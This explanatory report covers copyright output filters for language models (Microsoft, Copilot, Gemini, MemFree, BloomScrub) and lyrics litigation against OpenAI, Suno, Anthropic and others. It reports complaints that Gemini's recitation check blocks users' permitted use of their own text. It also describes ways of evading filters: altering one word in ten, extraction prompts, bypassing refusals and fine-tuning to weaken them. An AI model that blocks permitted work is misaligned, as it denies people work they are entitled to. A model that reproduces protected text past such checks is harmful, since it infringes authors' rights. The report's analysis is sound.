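Microsoft sells a filter that covers song lyrics. According to Microsoft's *Protected material*, it scans the output of language models for known lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web content. It accepts a lyric excerpt of up to 11 words if the excerpt is relevant to the user's question and is not a substantial part of the lyrics. Longer excerpts count as harmful, as does a substantial part of a song's chords. The filter would therefore affect GEMA's requests for guitar chords even if an answer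 left out the words. Links to lyrics sites are acceptable.

Microsoft's limits depend on the type of text. For news, it flags passages of more than 200 characters that match the original word for word or are very similar to it. For personal stories and creative descriptions in recipes, the limit is 40 characters.

Microsoft also uses this technology in the content filter of Azure OpenAI, its service for businesses to run OpenAI's models. This does not show that ChatGPT has the same filter. An early version would have been little help with the German lyrics in the Munich case, because Microsoft's *Quickstart*, written while the feature was in preview, limits it to English.

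GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, has a similar check for computer code. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option to block suggestions of at least 150 characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Copilot can now instead show the programmer where the matching code came from and under what licence. GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions match public code. It compares each suggestion, along with some of the surrounding code, with an index of all public repositories on its site. It refreshes the index every few months, so recently published code may be missing. A lyrics filter could miss new songs in the same way, though a model is unlikely to have memorized a song released after its training.

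Naming the source works better for code than for lyrics, because many programmers publish code under licences that allow reuse on certain conditions. A hit song usually has no such licence, so a link to its publisher would not make a copy of the chorus lawful.

Google's Gemini models stop generating and return the code RECITATION when an answer may be too close to existing text. Users have complained that this also happens with text they are entitled to use. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a user called Halas wanted to translate material from their own website, and every source Google's check listed was a page on that site. Someone replied on Google's forum that there was no way to bypass the check. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a user called Martin_Phee reported that many requests began to fail after about 24,000 documents had been processed.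 The documents were freely available from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the check listed a patent application as the source.

These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often the check goes wrong. But they point to a limit of any matching program, which can detect that two texts are alike but not whether the user has permission. A lyricist who asks a chatbot to translate her own published song could have the same problem.

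### How long a match should be

Whether a filter would catch the passages in the Munich case depends heavily on the length of match it looks for. The table applies four limits to the passages the court singled out. Microsoft uses the 11-word and 200-character limits for lyrics and news, GitHub uses the 150-character limit for code, and Mueller and colleagues used the German limit of 160 characters. The character counts include spaces but not punctuation.

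| Passage | Length | More than 11 words | At least 150 characters without spaces | More than 160 characters | More than 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | 15 words, 107 characters | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "36 Grad" | 25 words, 126 characters | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "Es schneit" | 34 words, 178 characters | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| "Über den Wolken" | About 75 words, 426 characters | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

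The chorus of "Es schneit" has 145 characters without spaces, five too few to reach GitHub's limit. That limit is reasonable for code, where short passages are often standard and unprotected, but it would have let through three of the four passages that the court considered works in their own right.

The 160-character limit does not give chatbots a safe harbour either. It comes from section 10 of the German act on the copyright liability of upload platforms, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (UrhDaG), which treats up to 160 characters of a text as minor use if the user earns little or nothing from it. Under section 9, such use is presumed lawful only if the upload contains less than half of the original work and combines it with other content, and rightsholders can rebut the presumption. The rule is meant to stop platforms from automatically blocking harmless uploads. LG München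 I held that OpenAI was not comparable to a hosting platform because it was itself responsible for the content of its models.

Even Microsoft's 11 words could still infringe copyright in Europe, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an extract of 11 words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The Munich court held that the right to quote did not protect OpenAI, because a language model cannot pursue the purpose of a quotation, such as supporting an opinion or engaging with the work.

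A developer could shorten the window further, but the filter would soon block ordinary language. The first line of the "36 Grad" chorus contains "und es wird noch heißer" ("and it's getting even hotter"), so a filter with a five-word window would block a weather report that used the phrase. It would also block "Kommt alle aus dem Haus" ("everyone come out of the house"), a line from "Es schneit" that a parent might call out to children.

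The program could avoid this by varying the window with the request. If a user asks for "36 Grad" by name, it could compare the answer with that one song and flag even short matches. For a question about the weather, it could search the whole store for long matches only. The program would have to recognise which song the user meant, and it could still miss lyrics the user didn't ask for. But it would have covered GEMA's prompts, which all concerned a named song.

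### Altered lines

A filter for exact matches can also miss near-copies, because one changed word breaks a match. A model could keep every matching run below ten words by changing only one word in ten. It could reproduce a 300-word song with 30 changes and leave 90% of the words in their original places. For the 15 words from "Männer", one change near the middle would be enough.

The court's second order explicitly covers altered versions of the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. A listener would surely still recognise a verse with one wrong word in ten. A filter should not rely on the share of an answer that matches the lyrics. If the four lines from "Männer" appeared in a 200-word answer, only 7.5% of it would match, but the lines would still be recognisable.

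A filter can work during generation instead of checking the finished answer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, the study that tested models on chart songs, introduced and tested one such method, called MemFree decoding. Before adding each token, the system uses a Bloom filter to check whether the token would complete a fixed-length sequence from the training data. If so, the system has to choose a different token. The output therefore can't contain an exact copy of that length or longer.

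Suppose the window is five words and the model has written "last ferry leaves at". The filter blocks "dawn", so the system picks "noon". The next four windows all contain "noon" and match nothing in the store, so the model can continue with "and the harbour falls". The filter blocks another word only when it would complete another run of five correct words.

The researchers found that this filter blocked every exact copy but still let training data through. Models produced near-copies, sometimes from the original prompts and more easily when prompted for the same text in a different style or format. Normalising the text catches simple format changes, but no list of rules can anticipate every variant. The method is therefore better suited to preventing long exact quotations than to blocking text that is still recognisable under the German test.

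*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) adds a rewriting step. Its method, BloomScrub, uses a Bloom filter to search a finished answer for long quotations from a store of texts, has a model rewrite them, and repeats the search. If a quotation above the chosen length remains, the system can decline to answer. This guarantees that no exact quotation above that length from a stored text reaches the user. The guarantee does not cover paraphrases. A rewritten chorus of "36 Grad" that kept the heat, the loud beat and the missing fan in the same order might still count as an adaptation.

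A filter could instead measure edit distance and so tolerate a few changes. It would catch more altered verses, but also more parodies, translations and discussions that quote a few lines. Each comparison would also take more computation than a simple lookup. A practical system might use short exact sequences to find candidate songs, then compare the answer closely only with those.

### The guardrails in *Concord v Anthropic*

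Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has made a binding commitment to filter lyrics, while most companies decide for themselves whether to do so. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over its use of lyrics, listing 500 songs as examples, and asked for a preliminary injunction. On 2 January 2025 the judge approved the parties' agreement on part of that request, set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025).

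Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards and to apply them to text input and output in future models and products. It may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude still reproduces their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain in detail when and how it will deal with the problem or state clearly that it will not. The publishers can also ask the court to step in quickly.

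The agreement covers partial lyrics and works derived from them, so an altered chorus could lead to a complaint. It does not describe how the guardrails work, specify how long a match must be or give a success rate. It requires Anthropic to maintain the guardrails and respond when they fail, whereas the Munich order prohibits the infringing answers themselves and allows a fine for each breach. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. A spokesperson said Claude was not designed for copyright infringement and that the company already had "numerous processes" to prevent it, according to The Lawyer Mag's *AI company Anthropic agrees to chatbot ‘guardrails’ in lyrics lawsuit*.

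The parties still disputed whether Anthropic could train future models on the lyrics. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)* reports that the judge refused to prohibit this for the time being and did not consider outputs because the agreement already covered them.

The publishers later alleged that Anthropic had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers while developing the guardrails, and had thereby learned that users were obtaining lyrics. In October 2025 the judge found these allegations sufficient for the contributory infringement claim to proceed, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* adds that the publishers had also adequately argued that Anthropic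 profited from letting the infringement continue. The judge was assessing the complaint and had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

In April 2026 Anthropic argued that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge complained at a later hearing that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute.

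The Munich court also counted OpenAI's safeguards against it, though for another reason. OpenAI argued that rightsholders had consented to ordinary uses of their lyrics by putting them online without restrictions. The court replied that rightsholders could hardly have been expected to foresee copies inside a model, since developers themselves consider such copies undesirable and take measures against them. A company would still be unwise to go without a filter to avoid such arguments, because it would probably reproduce more lyrics.

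### What remains in the weights

GEMA can enforce LG München I's two orders, one on the models and one on the chatbot's answers, before the appeal is over if it provides €200,000 in security for each. A filter can help OpenAI comply with the order on answers, but it would have to be very reliable because the court held that ChatGPT makes a song available to the public as soon as users can call it up, even if no one does.

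The court held that a memorized lyric is a copy even if extracting it is difficult or requires full access to the model's parameters. It allowed that a work that is difficult to access might not be available to the public, but a copy does not have to be publicly available. Even if a filter blocked every line of the nine songs, OpenAI would therefore still be in breach of the separate order on the models for as long as GPT-4 or GPT-4o contained the lyrics.

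## How courts have treated memorized text

The order on the models is justified only if lyrics in a model's weights legally count as a copy. LG München I held that they do, and that OpenAI rather than the user is responsible for the copies in ChatGPT's answers. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy. The courts disagreed partly because they had very different evidence.

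### Why the court called the weights a copy

Section 16 of the German Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works. It implements Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can let people perceive the work, either directly, as with a printed page, or with equipment, as with a record.

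GEMA therefore had to show that the models fixed the lyrics in some form and that people could perceive the lyrics from that form. On fixation, the court pointed out that a copy need not resemble the original. Courts already treat thumbnails of pictures as copies, and they do the same even for fragments of a broadcast that pass briefly through a satellite decoder's memory.

The court relied mainly on comparisons with two file formats. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though compression discards sound that people cannot hear. A progressive JPEG file first stores a coarse version of a picture and then adds detail, so the information about any one part of the picture is scattered through the file. The court therefore considered it enough that the model could use what it had derived from training to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduced the lyrics. In its view,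 it did not matter that training had broken the lyrics up into parameters, or that these yield only probabilities.

Perception was easier to establish. A user needed only the chatbot, a device with a screen and a plain question.

OpenAI accepted that the training data had helped shape the parameters but denied that this fixed the lyrics in them. It argued that with every earlier technology, one could identify the data that embodied a work, even if the data were fragmented, whereas no parameter or group of parameters in a language model represents a particular text. OpenAI added that nothing fixed together with the parameters defines a way to retrieve the lyrics repeatedly.

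That last point weakens the comparison with MP3. An MP3 file contains one recording, and any standard player will recover the same sound from it every time. The parameters that produce "Atemlos" also produce recipes and business letters, and the output depends on the prompt, the temperature and chance. But the German definition does not require a copy to be separable from other data or perfectly reliable. A compressed archive of many songs can store a phrase once and use it to rebuild several of them. Some of the data then belong to no single song, but the archive surely still contains a copy of each one.

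The legal scholars Leistner and Antoine, who doubt that memorization is reproduction, had cited decisions of the EU Court of Justice to argue that a copy must be identifiable. In one of these, *Levola Hengelo*, the EU court held that the taste of a spreadable cheese cannot be a copyright work, because people experience taste subjectively and the authorities must be able to identify a protected object clearly. The Munich judges found no such requirement for copies in these decisions. Their reply is convincing, because the words of "Männer" are clearly identifiable even if nobody can say which weights produce them.

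The court took much of its reasoning from other German scholars. Pesch and Böhme had made the comparison with JPEG files. Sesing-Wagenpfeil had described memorization as a strong built-in tendency to follow a particular path. This fits how a model produces a chorus, since each correct word makes the next one likely. The court sided with Pesch and Böhme against Raue on whether a text is still a copy if someone can perceive it only with special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters.

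In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. Under that test, a chorus that a model prints in every second chat would be a copy, but one that it prints in one chat out of a million probably would not. The Munich court might count the second chorus too, since it held that a work can be a copy even if it is difficult to perceive. The nine songs would probably count as copies under either test. Lemley and Cooper call their predicted result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. They disclose that Lemley has represented the defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including Meta and Anthropic.

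### Three phases and the mining exception

OpenAI argued that even if the models did contain copies, the text and data mining exception allowed them. To assess this, the court divided the life of a model into three phases, as the Hamburg Regional Court had done in a 2024 case about LAION, an organisation that compiled a dataset of images:

| Phase | What happens | Does the mining exception apply? |
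|---|---|---|
| Compiling the data | The developer collects texts and converts them into a machine-readable format | Yes, to the copies needed for the analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out |
| Training | Software analyses the data and adjusts the parameters | Not to works that the model memorizes |
| Use | People enter prompts and receive answers | Not to lyrics in the answers |

The exception covers automated analysis that extracts information about patterns, trends and correlations. A developer may learn from a lyric which words commonly occur together or how German sentences work, because copyright does not protect such information. But the developer usually has to copy the lyric to analyse it. The law allows this copying without payment, on the assumption that a copy used only for analysis does not harm the author's ability to exploit the work.

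The judges sided with OpenAI on part of this argument, agreeing that the exception applies to AI training in principle. They accepted its evidence that EU legislators had known about the use of data for training, and noted that the German legislature had explicitly mentioned machine learning.

OpenAI then argued that the exception must also cover any copies that training leaves in the model, or it would fail to promote new technology as intended. The court disagreed because the EU rule covers only copies made for text and data mining, and a memorized lyric serves no further analysis. OpenAI had also said that its models were not designed to reproduce their training data, which made it hard to argue that the memorized copies served any purpose. The court refused to extend the exception by analogy because authors would then bear, without payment, a risk that the developers had created.

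In paragraph 209, the court wrote that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization with the technology available. Elsewhere it recorded as undisputed that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from reproducing training data. Together, these statements could make nearly all unlicensed training on protected works unlawful in Germany. But the court did not have to decide this, because GEMA had not sued over the copies in the training set. It also did not explain whether the condition applies to each work separately. If it does not, a developer whose model memorized a pop song could also lose the exception for an obscure article that the model never memorized.

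Because the court did not apply the exception to memorized text, it also did not have to decide whether GEMA's opt-out was valid. OpenAI had argued that GEMA lacked the authority to opt out and had not done so in machine-readable form. A higher court that did apply the exception would have to resolve that dispute.

The court also rejected two other copyright exceptions that OpenAI invoked. OpenAI claimed to be a research organisation because its parent was a non-profit. Under German law, an organisation with commercial aims qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognised mandate in the public interest, and OpenAI had claimed neither. OpenAI also argued that the lyrics were a trivial part of the dataset, relying on a rule for works that appear incidentally beside a main work, such as a painting in the background of a photograph. The court found no main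 work, because OpenAI had not explained why a training set should count as one.

### Who makes the copy in an answer

When ChatGPT prints a lyric, it creates one copy in the working memory of the user's device and another in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI argued that the user alone makes these copies, because the prompt starts the process and largely determines the answer.

Under German case law, the maker of a copy is whoever brings it about technically. The court held that OpenAI was the maker because it selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models, designed their architecture and was responsible for the memorization. GEMA's lawyers had triggered the answers, but their questions did not determine the content.

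The judges contrasted ChatGPT with online services that record radio programmes on request. The user of such a service counts as the maker of the recording because the service only provides the equipment. The judges also rejected a comparison with online marketplaces, which are not responsible for the content of sellers' offers. OpenAI could not rely on the right to make private copies either, because only natural persons have that right.

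The court accepted that responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an answer, but it did not define provocation. OpenAI's riddle is an easy case because the user supplied every word in disguised form. A user who bypasses the chatbot's training to refuse is a harder case. If provocation means supplying the content, OpenAI would still be liable, since the lyrics would come from the model. If it means defeating the safeguards, the user might be responsible instead. A prompt that contains the first verse and asks for the second could also be argued either way.

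A company with good safeguards could therefore have a better defence against claims over answers, though not against an order on the models.

### *GEMA v Suno*

On 31 July 2026, GEMA won a second case, against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth, both by training on them in the United States and by storing them in a model's parameters in Germany. "Atemlos" was in dispute again, this time over its music rather than its lyrics.

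Employees of GEMA and its lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Unlike the published judgment against OpenAI, this one records the number of attempts. Suno generates two recordings for each prompt:

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings |
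|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 |

GEMA told the court that its other prompts had also produced infringing recordings, and that for each song it had submitted the one that showed the infringement most strikingly.

Such selection matters more here than it did for the lyrics. A user who supplies a song's words also influences its tune, because the syllables and their stresses limit the rhythm. GEMA replied that the words determine only the stress and leave the model plenty of creative freedom. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a model never trained on a song would still produce a convincingly similar melody in one recording out of 10,000. The chance of at least one such coincidence would be about 3.5% in 352 recordings,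 compared with 0.08% in eight. A long, close match would be far less likely to arise by chance, but the example shows why it is useful to know the number of attempts when the match is a musical resemblance rather than 14 lines of identical text.

GEMA had supplied the complete lyrics in its prompts, yet the court still prohibited the resulting recordings. This is consistent with the OpenAI judgment if provocation depends on who supplied the material in dispute, because GEMA was suing over the music and had not supplied the melody.

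GEMA also defined memorization more carefully this time, saying that a model has memorized training data if it can reproduce them "in whole or in part". In 2025, the court had spoken of a complete adoption. The broader definition fits evidence of partial copying better, but GEMA still alleged that Suno's model contained the complete, unchanged songs.

The court again compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files and heard research on how to recover training data, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). That report appeared in The Freelance, a British journalists' union newsletter, and draws on a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. GEMA again submitted the 2021 study by Carlini's team, this time as evidence that Suno knew, or should have known, that models memorize.

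Suno had trained its model in the United States, but stored it on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses. The court could therefore treat the memorized music as a copy made in Germany. It also assessed the American training under US law and, as The Freelance reports, devoted 30 pages to fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloads, and the court found that Suno had no lawful access to them.

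The second judgment adds only limited support for the theory of memorized copies because, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes, GEMA brought both cases before the same chamber of the same court.

### The opposite result in London

*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty, a picture agency, had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and dropped its copyright claim over the training during the trial. It also dropped its copyright claim over the outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them. Its main remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

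On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim in the High Court. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a set of downloaded weights. But she held that a model that does not store or reproduce any of the works is not a copy of them, even if its developer trained it on them.

The Freelance describes the Suno judgment as a direct contradiction of this ruling. The courts do describe model weights in opposite ways, since the London judge saw them as the product of learned patterns, much as OpenAI does. But Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, not that the finished model contained its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to decide what would follow if a simple prompt made the model reproduce a recognisable photograph.

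The Munich court might also have dismissed a claim on that evidence, because its reasoning depends on outputs in which people can recognise the work. A British claimant with evidence like GEMA's could argue that *Getty* does not apply to a model that has memorized the work. The legal difference may be smaller than the results suggest. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

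### Regurgitation in American cases

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* counts more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. American judges have mainly asked whether training is fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Under this approach, the output users see can matter more than what the model's weights contain.

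In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training Anthropic's models on the authors' books was fair use, even though he assumed that the models had memorized them. The authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and Alsup said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. A filter that keeps memorized text from reaching users can therefore help an American developer in a way that it could not help OpenAI under the Munich order on the models.

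In *Kadrey v Meta*, decided the same month, Meta's expert, by contrast, could not get the company's Llama models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that the models could not reproduce enough of the books to matter. Fifty words is a tiny part of a novel but long enough to contain the whole chorus of "36 Grad" twice. A 50-word limit that makes sense for books could therefore miss most of what GEMA found.

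There is also a dispute over how hard a tester may try to make a model reproduce text. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, that courts should judge how far AI transforms the works by its outputs under realistic conditions. GEMA's questions would meet that standard fairly well, since people do ask for lyrics by title. GEMA's instruction telling its agents that they knew all lyrics is less typical, and experiments that fine-tune a chatbot to weaken its refusals are even further from ordinary use.

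### The appeal and the EU Court of Justice

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court under file number 6 U 3662/25 e. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists it as pending in its case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The appeal judges can decide for themselves whether memorized text is a copy and whether the mining exception covers it.

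They could also ask the EU Court of Justice, which has the final say on the directives behind both rules. MME expects the case could eventually reach that court. In June 2025, GEMA had asked LG München I to refer the case. The judges refused because they had no doubts about how to interpret the directives, and as a court of first instance they were free to decide without a referral. Their confidence is a little surprising, since they acknowledged, when discussing OpenAI's negligence, that the highest courts had not yet settled these points.

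A different case, *Like Company v Google*, has already reached the EU court. A Hungarian news publisher sued over the use of its articles by Google's chatbot Gemini, and a court in Budapest referred four questions to the EU court on 3 April 2025. GEMA complained in Munich that the questions rested on an imprecise description of the technology. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel of judges for important cases, heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google.

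The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

Szpunar considers the relevant part to be the chatbot's use of articles that it fetches from the web while answering a question. GEMA's lawyers had taken care to exclude this kind of retrieval. He advised that it may infringe press publishers' rights. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the two routes to infringement as answers that let readers skip the article and scraping that gets past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use. A ruling on these points might help decide when a chatbot's provider is responsible for an answer, but it would not establish whether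 a model's weights can be a copy.

Szpunar nevertheless discussed training at length to assist the court, and warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, and examined the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. On the mining exception, he found no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable harm to rightsholders. This favours developers on training in general, but it does not necessarily help OpenAI with the nine lyrics, because LG München I also accepted that the exception applies to training and objected only to the copies that remained in the model.

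Legal scholars disagree about how much the EU court should decide now. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve reproduction and that a chatbot's answers may count as communication to the public. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urge the court to be cautious, though they acknowledge that others see the case as a potential landmark.

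An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation and court cases, lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar and leave the training questions unanswered, OpenAI's appeal could give them a much better opportunity to decide whether a model's weights can contain a copy, because the parties in that case agree that the lyrics were in the training data and the case file includes outputs for each song.
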